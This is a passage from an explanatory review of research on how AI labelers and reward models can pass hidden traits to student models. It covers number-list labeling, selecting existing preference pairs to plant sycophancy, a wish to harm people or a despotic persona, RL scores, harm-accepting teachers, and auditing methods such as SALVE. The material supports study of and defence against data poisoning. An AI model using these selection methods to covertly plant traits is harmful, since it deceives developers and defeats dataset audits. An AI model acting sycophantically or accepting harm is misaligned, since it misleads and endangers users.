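Christian and colleagues write that the bias shows up in the behavior of models trained against these reward models, but they infer this from the highest-scoring words and did not train any such models. One-word answers to unusual questions are also very different from what a reward model normally scores. In a long reply about a career decision, a slight preference for words about freedom could easily matter less than the quality of the advice. But the preference could also add up over many training steps, since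 reinforcement learning trains the model toward whatever the reward model scores higher.

A base model's leanings can hide a labeler's influence or be mistaken for it. In Google's trial comparing human and AI labels, each student trained against its own reward model. If both reward models started from the same language model, they would have shared its leanings, which would make the two students more alike than their labels were. Detecting what a labeler adds to a student's values requires answers that differ in those values and enough labels to outweigh the reward model's initial leanings.

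## Traits planted in a labeler and passed on through preference pairs

Research on subliminal learning has found that a student model can sometimes pick up a trait from training data that show no meaningful trace of it. A preference label might therefore pass on values even when the two answers it compares express the same ones.

Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the setup. A teacher model receives an instruction such as "You love owls" and then continues short lists of numbers. For example, it might continue 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711 with 654, 823, 571, 298 and 436. The researchers discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format, then use SFT to train a student on the rest. The student starts from the same base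 model as the teacher and never receives the instruction, but after training it often names the owl as its favorite animal.

The instruction must slightly change which numbers the teacher writes, but researchers disagree about how those numbers make the student favor owls. One proposal is that making "owl" more probable inside a model also makes certain unrelated numbers more probable. Another is that the signal lies in a few places where teachers with different traits would have continued the list differently. A third is that the student learns an internal shift that imitates the effect of the instruction. Cloud and colleagues held that transfer through numbers requires the teacher and student to share a base model, but Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models.

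In all these experiments the teacher wrote the training text. A labeler writes none of it, so it can pass on a trait only through its choices.

### A labeler that ranks lists of numbers

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether choices are enough. Their student and labeler were both copies of Qwen 2.5 7B. The student, which had no instruction about animals, wrote five continuations of each list. The labeler then calculated how likely each continuation was under two system prompts. One was "You are a helpful assistant" and the other began "You love cats". The score of a continuation c of prompt p was

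Δ(c) = log P(c | p, cat prompt) − log P(c | p, neutral prompt).

A positive score means the cat prompt makes the list more likely. The highest-scoring list became the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring one became the rejected answer. The team trained one student with SFT on at most 10,000 chosen lists and another with DPO on at most 30,000 pairs.

They also trained a DPO student on the same pairs with the labels swapped, and an SFT student on the rejected lists. For a control, they gave the labeler the neutral prompt both times. That makes every score zero, so they picked the most and least likely lists under the neutral prompt instead. Each student answered 50 versions of a multiple-choice question about its favorite animal, with cat, lion, panda, penguin and phoenix as the options. The table shows the change in preference for the labeler's animal relative to the control student, presumably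 in percentage points.

| Animal and training | Original labels | Swapped labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, SFT | +0.90 | −0.32 | 1.22 |
| Cat, DPO | +5.47 | −7.87 | 13.34 |
| Cat, SFT then DPO | +2.13 | −4.44 | 6.57 |
| Lion, SFT | +1.98 | −0.28 | 2.26 |
| Lion, DPO | +9.51 | −3.73 | 13.24 |
| Lion, SFT then DPO | +8.01 | −4.12 | 12.13 |
| Panda, SFT | +1.04 | −0.31 | 1.35 |
| Panda, DPO | +0.29 | −1.07 | 1.36 |
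| Panda, SFT then DPO | +4.47 | −0.01 | 4.48 |

The DPO results for cat and lion are the best evidence that a labeler's choices can pass on a trait. In each comparison, both students trained on the same lists, written by a model with no planted preference, and the only difference was that one student's labels were swapped. When the labeler saw "Produce numbers" instead of the original prompt, the gap between original and swapped labels was always largest for the animal in the labeler's system prompt, a pattern that a general shift toward animals would not produce.

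Magistrali and colleagues also tested students from the original kind of experiment, in which students imitated lists by an animal-loving teacher. Those students gained 6.52 points for cat, 1.40 for lion and 4.64 for panda. The team describes its own overall effect as larger for both cat and lion, but its cat figure is the gap between two students trained in opposite directions, while the 6.52 is one student's distance from the control. Measured from the control, the labeler's choices moved the student slightly less than the teacher's text did for cat (5.47 against 6.52) and much more for lion.

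DPO had almost no effect with panda. The team suspects that the labeler's initial preference for pandas was too weak, although they had picked all three animals because the labeler showed some preference for them. Each figure comes from a single trained student, so it is hard to tell how much the figures would change in a second run.

A second round of training increased the difference between original and swapped labels with SFT but reduced it with DPO, although the abstract reports that the trait grows stronger over repeated rounds. In this round, the trained students wrote new lists, the labeler scored them, and the team trained again. With SFT, the difference grew from 1.22 to 1.92 for cat, from 2.26 to 3.72 for lion and from 1.35 to 1.92 for panda. With DPO, it shrank from 13.34 to 8.24 for cat, from 13.24 to 9.58 for lion and from 1.36 to 0.18 for panda. The second round is also a weaker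 test of the labels, because the two students no longer trained on the same lists.

### How far this is from ordinary labeling

An ordinary labeler doesn't subtract a neutral score. Suppose list A has a log-likelihood of −40.5 under the neutral prompt and −40.0 under the cat prompt, while list B has −30.0 and −30.2. List B is far likelier under both prompts, so a labeler given the cat prompt that picked the likelier list would choose B. After the subtraction, A scores +0.5 and B scores −0.2, so the labeler would choose A. The subtraction removes almost everything that normally determines a choice and leaves the effect of the cat prompt. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) reports that traits can also pass through a judge's scores during reinforcement learning. Kim and Choi calculate that subtracting a neutral judge's scores would remove 96 to 99.6 percent of the judges'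 effect in their own design.

Magistrali and colleagues tested a setup closer to normal practice. They showed the labeler two lists, in both orders, and asked which one better reflected its "inner preferences". They then trained one student on the original labels and another on swapped labels, and measured the share of questions on which the first student had the stronger preference for the target animal. If the trait had passed on as expected, that share should have been well above 50 percent. It was 0 percent for cat, 12 percent for lion and 34 percent for panda.

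The team reads this as a sign that written choices resist subliminal transfer. But a share of 0 percent means that the two students differed on every question, in the direction opposite to the one transfer would produce. Because the 50 questions are nearly identical, even a tiny difference between two students can produce a share close to 0 or 100 percent, so chance differences between training runs may explain these results. When the labeler had itself acquired the preference through training, the shares were 58 percent for lion and 70 percent for panda, but still 0 for cat. These tests neither establish nor rule out that a labeler's written choices can pass on a hidden trait.

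The labels probably carry enough information to pass on the trait, so transfer depends on whether training turns the pattern in them into a preference. Magistrali and colleagues count one bit per comparison, which is right for the label on a given pair. But their labeler also chose which two of the five lists to compare. There are 5 × 4 = 20 ways to pick a best and a worst list, so each prompt can convey up to log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. Even at one bit each, 30,000 labels hold 30,000 bits, while singling out one of five animals takes fewer than three.

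### Choosing which existing pairs to keep

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, planted traits without writing any answers or changing any labels. Their method, logit-linear selection, only decides which pairs of an existing preference dataset to keep. It scores a pair by

w = Δ(y⁺) − Δ(y⁻), where Δ(y) = log P(y | p, s) − log P(y | p),

and s is an instruction that describes the trait. This Δ is almost the same quantity that Magistrali and colleagues used, except that the comparison is with no instruction at all. A high w means that the instruction shifts the scoring model toward the chosen answer and away from the rejected one.

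Suppose the instruction is to reply only in Spanish, and both answers are in English. The instruction lowers the log-probability of the chosen answer by 8 and that of the rejected answer by 9, so the pair still scores +1. Reversing the label would change the score to −1.

Shetty (2026), one of the method's inventors, describes the experiments in the lecture *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*. The team had OLMo 2 7B score the pairs in Tulu 2.5, a general dataset for training helpful assistants, and kept the highest-scoring tenth. They removed examples directly related to the trait, so the data for an animal never mentioned that animal and the data for a foreign language were entirely in English. They then trained student models on the remaining pairs and tested them without the instruction.

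The students mentioned the animal in answers to general-knowledge questions, replied in the foreign language, or took on the persona of a despotic ruler, depending on the instruction used to select the pairs. A student trained on pairs selected for elephants warned of "the elephant in the bushes", meaning large unexpected bills, when giving advice on personal budgets. The effects also appeared when the student and the model that scored the pairs came from different model families.

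In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) reproduced the transfer between model families. They had OLMo 2 1B pick 25,000 of 740,000 pairs, once for sycophancy and once for a wish to harm people, and trained five students on each set. The students included versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Rnj-1 as well as two OLMo models. All five showed more of the target trait than before training, and more than students trained on randomly chosen pairs.

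It is less clear how well these two traits were hidden. If an instruction to be evil makes a chosen answer more likely, that answer may be a little harsher than the rejected one, and a student could learn harshness from such pairs in the ordinary way. This explanation fits the foreign-language result less well, because the kept pairs were all in English. Another reason for caution comes from a related method that passed traits between model families through filtered answers to ordinary questions. A later investigation found faint traces of the trait in those answers, which human readers and language models could often identify.

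### Why small tilts add up

Aden-Ali and colleagues explain the method using an approximate regularity in language models, which lets them represent each prompt and answer as a list of roughly 10,000 numbers and each instruction as another list of the same length. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the products approximates the log-probability of the answer under that instruction. Adding an instruction therefore acts like a shift in a fixed direction, and every preference pair aligns slightly with or against that direction.

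In the full dataset, these leanings largely cancel, but selection keeps the pairs that lean the same way. Suppose each of 25,000 kept pairs leans toward Spanish by 0.02 and randomly leans toward or away from some other trait by 1. The leanings toward Spanish add up to 500, while those for the other trait typically add up to about 158 in one direction or the other. The combined leaning toward Spanish is therefore larger, even though no single pair looks related to Spanish.

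Shetty also presents a theorem that if a student comes close to minimizing the DPO loss on the kept pairs, training moves it in a direction correlated with the change the instruction would have caused in the original model. The proof assumes the regularity above and a scoring model nearly identical to the student before training. The explanation for transfer between model families also assumes that different models represent prompts and answers in similar ways.

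Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes that share the paper's title, *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, add that the pairs probably strengthen a tendency the student already has rather than teach it anything new. An instruction could also have brought out that tendency. This would explain how labels on number lists can affect a preference for cats without spelling out "cat".

The same theory links selection to labeling. If a labeler always chose the answer with the higher Δ, every pair would favor its trait without any pairs being discarded. The labeler in Magistrali and colleagues' main experiment did essentially this. A real labeler judges quality, which may have little to do with Δ, so its choices would favor the trait only weakly, if at all. None of these experiments measured how weak that preference can be and still change a student.

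Selection doesn't work on every dataset. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that selecting pairs could make a student sycophantic with Tulu 2.5, but hardly at all with OLMo 3's size-labeled Qwen3 pairs. Using the 25,000 pairs that scored highest for sycophancy, instead of 25,000 random pairs, increased the student's rate of giving in by less than 3 points. With OLMo 3's own training settings, the selected pairs made no difference. The researchers think the sycophancy signal was already spread through the whole dataset, which would leave little for selection to concentrate.

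### Settings that strengthen the transfer

Developers often use regularization to limit how far training can move a student from its starting point. In November 2026, Feng and colleagues reported that this strengthened hidden traits rather than suppressing them.

The researchers mainly used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the model's original weights alone and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the correction can change the matrix, so a lower rank limits the change more. The researchers trained students on 25,800 number lists written by a teacher model that preferred cats. A student trained with a rank of 1 named the cat as its favorite animal 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a student whose weights were all free to change. Penalizing large weight changes also strengthened the transfer, as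 did adding more data. With 500,000 different lists, even the unrestricted student acquired the preference.

For preference pairs, the team used logit-linear selection with the instruction "You really love owls". Whenever the trait passed on, it was stronger with LoRA than with unrestricted training. The team also varied DPO's β, which at higher values keeps the student closer to its reference model. On SHP, a public preference dataset, raising β from 0.04 to 0.16 strengthened the preference for owls, while at 0.02 students barely acquired it.

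Feng and colleagues hypothesize that an unrestricted student can fit the training examples one by one, partly by memorizing them, while a restricted student has to find a simple change that fits many examples at once. A love of cats or owls may be such a change. The researchers also tuned the learning rate for each setting and reported the rate that produced the strongest trait among students that still wrote coherently. The results therefore show how much transfer a setting allows, and a developer who tunes for something else may see less transfer.

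These findings make weak or negative results harder to interpret. Magistrali and colleagues' labels might have a larger effect for pandas under other settings, and so might written choices. Results also depend on the question used to test the student. Feng and colleagues found that many Qwen students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favorite animal in one word, yet brought up their animal in answers to everyday questions. Multiple-choice questions prevent the "Qwen" answer but can't show whether a student mentions its animal in everyday answers.

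### Recovering the trait from the pairs

Reading a preference dataset may not reveal how it will change a model trained on it. Training on the OLMo 3 preference pairs made the student more sycophantic, though an auditor might reasonably have expected the opposite. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the pairs for agreement with the user and marked it in 5.9 percent of the chosen answers and 6.4 percent of the rejected ones. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false belief, the labels favored that answer only 10.6 percent of the time.

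Removing suspicious pairs didn't reduce sycophancy either. The researchers ranked the pairs by how closely the internal difference between the two answers matched the change that DPO had caused in the student, then removed as many as 60,000 of the top pairs. Filtering is so difficult because a random sample of about 75,000 pairs, less than 30 percent of the dataset, was enough to produce the full effect.

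Hu and colleagues published a method in September 2026 that looks at the dataset as a whole. It searches for a system prompt under which an untrained model would already fit the data well. If a teacher wrote the data under a hidden instruction, in theory no other prompt fits better on average than that instruction. The search is hard because any text could be the prompt.

Their method, SALVE, starts with a "soft prompt", a set of 128 vectors that take the place of words in the system prompt. Training adjusts these vectors to fit the data and leaves the model unchanged. The researchers then ask the model to repeat its system prompt, which makes it put the vectors into words. Because the first attempt is often generic, SALVE builds the text sentence by sentence. In each round it generates 16 continuations of each of the four best drafts, tests them on 256 training examples and keeps the four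 that fit best.

SALVE, which puts soft prompts into words, recovered a prompt naming the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on number lists from teacher models that preferred cats, dogs, eagles or owls. An earlier method of the same kind succeeded in 7 of 20 runs, and seven other prompt-search methods never succeeded. SALVE also recovered the animal from lists that had barely changed a Llama student trained on them. But the same lists did pass on the preference when only the student's embeddings, the vectors that represent its vocabulary, were trained. A dataset that seems harmless with one training method can therefore still contain a trait that another method brings out.

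Hu and colleagues searched for the prompt with the lowest DPO loss on the preference pairs selected for sycophancy and for a wish to harm people. They ran the search three times for each of the five student models. Given each recovered prompt, one language model predicted five ways training might change behavior, and another checked whether any prediction matched the planted trait. For nearly every student, at least one run produced a prompt that usually led to the right prediction, while prompts recovered from random pairs almost never did.

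Individual runs were unreliable. From the pairs selected for harm, OLMo 2 1B produced a prompt beginning "Imagine you're a malevolent AI", which led to a correct prediction every time. From the pairs selected for sycophancy, one run with Llama 3.1 8B produced only a friendly remark about a movie, which led to a correct prediction in 10 percent of attempts. An auditor would need to try several runs, and probably several models, before concluding that a dataset was clean.

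Hu and colleagues tested only datasets built to contain a hidden effect. An ordinary preference dataset would be a harder test, because its labeler's choices mostly reward qualities such as thoroughness and clear formatting. They note that a single prompt may capture only a dataset's most prominent effects, so a recovered prompt might describe those qualities and miss a faint trait. The OLMo 3 pairs would make a good next test, because nobody planted the sycophancy in them and its strength in the trained student is already known.

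## Traits passed on through a labeler's scores in reinforcement learning

In the experiments with preference pairs, the texts stayed fixed during training. In reinforcement learning with GRPO, the student keeps writing new answers, and the labeler gives it only one number for each. Kim and Choi tested whether a labeler's fondness for an animal can still pass to the student. It sometimes did, but the effect was small, and they detected it only when the labeler and the student were built from the same model.

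### Forty-eight versions of one experiment

The students were Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B. For each prompt, a student wrote eight lists, either of invented words or of numbers such as 3.47. The labeler was a copy of the student's starting model that the researchers had given a favorite animal, either with a system prompt ("You love elephants") or by fine-tuning. It scored each list by log-likelihood, a measure of how probable the text was under the labeler. Unlike Magistrali and colleagues, the researchers did not subtract a neutral labeler's score. Any list that broke the format rules or contained either animal's name got the lowest score in its group.

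Training on such scores also changes a student in ways that have nothing to do with animals, so the researchers ran everything in pairs. Two copies of the student started with the same weights and prompts. One trained with a labeler that favored elephants, for example, and the other with a labeler that favored tigers. After 80 steps of 256 lists each, the researchers measured the margin

B = average of [log P("elephant") − log P("tiger")]

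over 40 half-finished answers to questions about the student's preferences. They defined transfer as

S = ½ × (change in B with the elephant labeler − change in B with the tiger labeler).

S can be positive even when the student's preference for the labeler's animal has weakened. In one set of Llama runs with number lists, the margin for sloths over lemurs fell by 0.59 in the student with the sloth labeler and by 0.77 in the student with the lemur labeler, so S was +0.09. In most conditions, both students moved in the same direction and differed only in how far.

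The experiment had 48 conditions, which combined two students, two ways of instilling the preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. Kim and Choi excluded two conditions because too few of the Qwen student's first lists followed the rules. They repeated each of the other 46 with 8 to 28 pairs of runs. Transfer was significant in 17 conditions at a 5 percent false-discovery rate, meaning that about one in twenty such findings is expected to be a false alarm. An 18th narrowly missed that threshold but passed the looser one used for the main count. All 18 effects were toward the labeler's preference, and six came from number lists, which can't contain any letters of an animal's name.

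S averaged 0.035 across these 18 conditions, which means that the ratio between the probabilities of the two names differs by about 7 percent between the paired students. If one student splits its answers evenly between the two names, the other splits them about 52 to 48 in favor of the first. When the researchers remeasured eight conditions at higher numerical precision, transfer was 1.3 to 5 times as large, so the 7 percent may be an underestimate.

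### From eight scores to an update

Suppose both labelers give six of the eight lists the same scores: −36, −34, −32, −28, −26 and −24. The elephant labeler gives list A −29.8 and list B −30.2, and the tiger labeler gives them the reverse. Both sets of scores have a mean of −30 and a standard deviation of 3.74, so GRPO's normalized scores are:

| List | Elephant run | Tiger run |
|---|---|---|
| Top list | +1.60 | +1.60 |
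| A | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| B | −0.05 | +0.05 |

Training makes list A slightly more likely in the elephant run and slightly less likely in the tiger run. The trait passes to the student only if the same weight changes also alter what it says about elephants and tigers. Kim and Choi use k for the strength of this link. A list's k is positive when making that list more likely also raises the margin B. To a first approximation, training on a group of lists changes B in proportion to the sum, over those lists, of standardized score times k.

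Suppose k is 1 for list A, −1 for list B, 0.5 for the top list and 0 for the rest. The sum is then 0.80 + 0.11 = 0.91 in the elephant run and 0.80 − 0.11 = 0.69 in the tiger run. Both students move toward elephants, mainly because of the top list, and half the difference between the sums is 0.11. If the values of k for A and B were swapped, half the difference would be −0.11, and each labeler would push its student toward the other's animal.

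In the example, the labelers' preferences matter only because they swap the order of two nearly tied lists. The order seems to be what matters in the real runs too. Replacing each group's scores with eight fixed values in the same order did not detectably change transfer in either of the two conditions tested.

### Four stages, and how each can fail

The researchers divide the process into four stages. The first, emission, is whether the animal affects the labeler's scores at all. They made eight versions of each labeler, with different wordings or fine-tuning runs, and had them all score the same lists. In 45 of the 46 conditions, scores differed more between labelers with different animals than between versions with the same animal, by about 40 percent for invented words and 10 percent for numbers. Labelers scoring words favored lists that shared letters with their animal's name. When scoring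 numbers, they slightly favored larger or smaller ones depending on the animal, but this preference was unrelated to the animal's real size.

Absorption is the correlation between the labelers' disagreement about a list and that list's k. It ranged from about −0.47 to +0.42, so a labeler can clearly favor certain lists yet have no effect on the student, or the opposite effect. Across 35 conditions, absorption averaged over the labeler's versions had a correlation of 0.49 with transfer, accounting for about a quarter of the variation in transfer. The condition with the highest absorption showed no clear transfer.

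One reason is that the student's lists change during training, and k changes with them. In one Qwen condition, the part of the reward that both labelers shared drew the student toward smaller numbers. For those numbers, the elephant labeler's preferences worked against elephants, and S ended at almost exactly zero. This third stage, which the paper calls transfer, covers everything between the first update and the last, including a great deal of chance. For a given pair of animals, differences between random seeds accounted for at least 96 percent of the variance in S, so almost nothing can be learned from a single pair of runs.

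The account explains results better than it predicts them. When the researchers recalculated the link between weights and margin at saved points during training, they got the direction of the next change right in 59 of 60 intervals. But when they used absorption to forecast which conditions would show significant transfer, they were right 57 percent of the time, less often than if they had always predicted no significant transfer (61 percent).

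Most of the effect disappears in the last stage, behavior. Only two of the twelve conditions in which the researchers sampled answers showed a change in the animal the students chose. The paired students' answers differed by about 0.9 percentage points in one and 1.7 in the other, and neither result was significant after correction for the number of tests. A shift in the margin doesn't always extend to the exact word a student would answer with. The Llama student with the sloth labeler had an S of +0.09 but didn't choose sloths more often, because the shift had not extended to "Sloth", the capitalized singular that begins a direct answer. In the warbler runs, S was only +0.03, but the shift did extend to the capitalized singular, and the students' choices changed slightly.

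### What causes the transfer

To test the cause, Kim and Choi had both labelers score every list, then split the scores into their average, which is the part the labelers share, and half their difference. In two conditions, they trained both students on the average alone. S fell from +0.073 to −0.034 in one and from +0.089 to +0.004 in the other, although the students changed about as much overall as before.

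This makes it unlikely that S came from a flaw in the procedure, but the result was almost certain in advance, because nothing in a shared reward would make two students diverge in a labeler's direction. Doubling the difference between the labelers is a harder test, and its results were unclear. S rose to +0.118 in one condition and fell to +0.045 in the other, and neither change was significant.

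Swapping the labeler provides better evidence. For Llama's number lists, the researchers fine-tuned eight labelers per animal that differed only in their random seed. Across 48 combinations of labelers and animal pairs, absorption measured before training had a correlation of 0.65 with transfer. With elephants and tigers, one seed had an absorption of −0.41 and produced an S of −0.093, while another had an absorption of +0.42 and produced an S of +0.092. Labelers trained to have the same preference could move the student toward either animal, and the average transfer over all 48 combinations was practically zero.

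The labeler also probably doesn't pass on a preference in the ordinary sense. In six conditions, the researchers replaced "You love" in the labeler's prompt with "You hate" or "You have read about". Transfer occurred in five conditions with "love", three with "hate" and two with the neutral wording, always toward the animal in the prompt. The word "slug" in the labeler's context, for example, seems to tilt its scores in much the same direction whatever the prompt says about slugs.

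The researchers also wrote prompts that named both animals, such as "You like sloths. You dislike lemurs." and the reverse. With these prompts, the difference between the labelers' scores was at most a fifth of its earlier size, and transfer was no longer clearly above zero (p = 0.057 over 48 pairs of runs). They got a similar result from labelers fine-tuned on comparisons that always named both animals. These labelers had learned the right preference and applied it to new comparisons, but their students did not move toward the favored animal. A labeler can therefore pass on an association that has little to do with what it prefers.

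### Labelers built from other models

When the researchers had Qwen score Llama's lists and Llama score Qwen's, none of the 46 conditions showed significant transfer. Average S fell from 0.016 to 0.002 (95 percent interval −0.001 to 0.005), so any remaining effect is probably less than a third as large. They also tried 8-billion-parameter labelers from both families in eight conditions that had shown transfer. None of the 16 combinations produced a significant effect, even when the labeler was a larger model from the student's own family.

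The animal still affected these labelers' scores, but they favored different lists from the student's own model, and the correlation between their preferences and that model's was never above 0.12. Each labeler favored lists linked to the animal in its own weights, and different models rarely share those links. The main exception was spelling, because every labeler tended to favor letters from its animal's name. Among Qwen's word lists, absorption measured with the Llama labeler did predict which conditions had the higher S.

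These tests used only eight pairs of runs per condition, so they could have missed weak effects in individual conditions. They still suggest that this route matters less when the labeler and the student are different models, as when Qwen3-32B scored OLMo 3's chat answers. Aden-Ali and colleagues' preference pairs carried traits between model families, but those pairs had been selected for leaning toward the trait. They were also ordinary text, and two models may share more associations in ordinary text than in lists of made-up words.

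### Rude, harsh and persuasive labelers

Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with three pairs of labelers. One labeler in each pair was told that it loved being rude, harsh or persuasive, and the other that it loved being polite, gentle or neutral, respectively. The students still wrote only lists, and the rules excluded both of the pair's adjectives. With three pairs of labelers, two students and two kinds of list, there were twelve conditions, each with 40 pairs of runs.

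At step 80, six conditions showed significant transfer, four toward the labeler's trait and two away from it. Harshness in Qwen with word lists had the largest effect size, 0.95. The effect size is the average shift divided by its standard deviation across pairs of runs, so it measures how consistent the shift was, not how harsh the student became.

The students' answers changed very little. The researchers calculated how likely each student was to describe its own manner with one adjective or the other, and which one it would choose. They did not have the students write replies and check those for rudeness. The choice of adjective moved toward the labeler's trait by at most one percentage point in three conditions, all with Qwen, and away from it by up to 0.8 points in two others.

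The measures also gave conflicting results in places. With Qwen's number lists, when the labeler's trait was a love of being rude, the main margin moved significantly toward politeness, while the forced-choice and open questions moved toward rudeness. The paper calls the results a safety risk in standard GRPO. The results show that a labeler's scores on meaningless lists can slightly change how a small model describes itself, but they don't show that the model becomes ruder to users.

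### Longer runs, written grades and richer scores

Longer training doesn't necessarily strengthen the effect. In one Llama condition, the researchers trained for 160 steps without lowering the learning rate. S peaked at about 0.10 near step 48, then fell to 0.02. They did not test students larger than 1.7 billion parameters.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, as Feng and colleagues did, that transfer through a teacher's text depends on LoRA. Kim and Choi seem to have updated all the student's weights and still found transfer through scores, so LoRA doesn't explain their result.

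A more important difference from ordinary practice is that the score was the labeler's likelihood for the text, which was almost identical to the student's own, rather than a written grade. Rounding to whole grades would hide most small preferences in any single answer. If a labeler's preference raises an answer's score by 0.02 points on a ten-point scale, the grade changes only when the unrounded score is very close to a rounding boundary, which happens about once in 50 answers if the scores are evenly spread. The average effect would remain, but with much more noise, so a student might need far more answers to learn the preference.

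A yes-or-no verdict can still have a large effect when the labeler's bias follows a pattern the student can recognize. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, used GRPO to train 7- and 8-billion-parameter students to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. The labelers were mostly from other model families, and the researchers made some stricter by accepting only answers the labeler judged almost certainly correct.

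In training, a Llama student gave twelve correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, and a Qwen labeler at the strictest setting rejected eleven of them. After training, the student refused to name 98 percent of the 187 such capitals it had known, none of which had appeared in training. It still named the capitals of present-day countries. The researchers then copied another strict labeler's verdicts and changed only the verdicts on those twelve answers by hand. The student refused to name 31 percent of the capitals when all twelve answers were accepted and 97 percent when all were rejected.

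When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama still correctly named 94 percent of the capitals it had refused to give. It also refused more often than its labelers did, rejecting 62 to 95 percent of the former-state capitals that the labeler would have accepted, depending on the labeler. By contrast, the labelers' knowledge of individual answers hardly carried over. Even graders that had the correct answers improved only about one answer in a hundred on new questions.

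Unlike a love of elephants, this bias is visible to anyone who sorts the verdicts by type of question. It also passed easily between model families, probably because both models can recognize a question about a former state. The experiments cover only short factual answers, and a single attempt with a refusal task was inconclusive.

Scoring every piece of an answer gives a student model more information than scoring the whole answer once, and it can pass on a disposition from one model family to another. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing to accept a risk of harming people and one less willing. Each version then scored student models' own answers to ordinary knowledge questions piece by piece, using the on-policy distillation that Lambert describes. Tang and Yen tested the students on workplace scenarios in which avoiding harm to people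 meant giving up part of a business goal.

| Teacher that gave the scores | Qwen2.5-7B avoids harm (%) | Granite-4.1-8B avoids harm (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm-accepting | 28.4 | 33.4 |
| Unmodified | 35.5 | 39.5 |
| Harm-avoiding | 35.8 | 42.5 |

The gap between students trained with the harm-accepting teacher and those trained with the harm-avoiding teacher was 7.4 points for Qwen and 9.1 for Granite, which comes from a different company. Nearly all of Qwen's gap came from the harm-accepting teacher, since the harm-avoiding teacher barely changed the Qwen student compared with the unmodified one. When students instead imitated text written by the same two teachers, the gaps were 27.7 and 23.5 points, though the training data differed as well as the method.

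Animal preferences also pass on much more strongly through on-policy distillation. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) used this method with a teacher and student built from the same base model. After about 5,000 samples of the student's own writing, the median increase in the probability of the target animal was between 0.09 and 0.31, depending on the animal. In contrast, Kim and Choi's students wrote about 20,000 lists, each of which received a single score, and the ratio between two names typically changed by 7 percent.

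## Attempts to reduce the labeler's mark

Developers can dilute a labeler's influence by adding other labelers, try to correct its judgment, or check some of its labels against people's. Researchers have tested all three approaches, but often without training a model with the resulting labels.

### Averaging several labelers

Averaging scores from several labelers shrinks the biases unique to each one but not those they all share. Suppose two labelers score answers out of 10. One adds a point for bulleted lists, the other adds a point for a friendly opening, and both add a point for length. Their average adds half a point for the list, half a point for the opening and a full point for length. With ten labelers who each have a different bias but all favor length, each individual bias adds only a tenth of a point to the average, while length still adds a full point.

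More generally, if each labeler's errors have variance σ², and the errors of any two labelers have correlation ρ, the average of K labelers has an error variance of

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/K].

With five labelers whose errors are uncorrelated, the typical error falls to 45 percent of a single labeler's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 77 percent, and adding more labelers could not bring it below 71 percent.

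*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared several judge models with more than two dozen others on about 8,700 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. It found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models get more capable, and that judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. A labeler from another company may therefore be less independent than it appears. This is only indirect evidence about preference labels, because models that miss the same exam questions may still differ in their style preferences, such as whether they favor responses with headings.

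Besides comparing single labelers, *Judging the Judges* trained Qwen3-4B on the combined scores of two. Each labeler rated an answer from 1 to 5, and the team used the probability it assigned to each rating to calculate an average rating and a variance V. The team then combined the two averages, giving each labeler a weight of 1/(1 + V). For example, a labeler that puts all its probability on 4 has a variance of 0 and a weight of 1. One that splits its probability evenly between 2 and 4 has an average of 3, a variance of 1 and a weight of 0.5. Their combined score is (4 + 0.5 × 3)/1.5, or 3.67, while a plain average would be 3.5.

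The team also dropped answers on which the two labelers disagreed too much. For medical questions the limit was 1.2 points, so the answer in the example would stay. A dropped answer gets the average score of the remaining answers in its GRPO group, so its normalized score is zero and the student learns nothing from it. The table shows how the students did on HealthBench.

| Labelers | Score |
|---|---|
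| None (untrained model) | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, average with dropping | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted with dropping | 0.364 |

Plain averaging produced a student that fell between the two single labelers' students, and only the combinations with dropping beat the best single labeler's student. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best combination scored 41.2 percent and the best single labeler's student scored 40.6 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

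Chance may also explain part of the medical gain. To choose the disagreement limit, the team trained students with Gemini and DeepSeek and tested them on 1,000 of the HealthBench questions. Removing no answers gave a score of 0.314 and removing 5 percent gave 0.330, but removing 2 percent gave only 0.273. Removing so few answers seems unlikely to do that much damage, so scores probably vary a good deal between training runs. The best combination's lead of 0.025 is smaller than that drop in score. GPT-4o-mini was also the evaluator as well as a labeler, though the same combination came first when GLM-5.3-Flash, from another model family, regraded the answers.

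The study also suggests that averaging these labelers, or dropping the examples they disagree on, would still reward length, because they all favor longer answers. The untrained model's answers averaged 1,610 characters. After training with a single labeler from OpenAI, Google or DeepSeek, the averages ranged from 3,016 to 4,742. The rubrics may explain this as much as any shared preference, since all the labelers used the same ones and a longer answer can satisfy more criteria. With GPT-4o-mini as the only labeler, a direct penalty on length cut the average from 3,869 characters to 1,815, and the student's score rose slightly.

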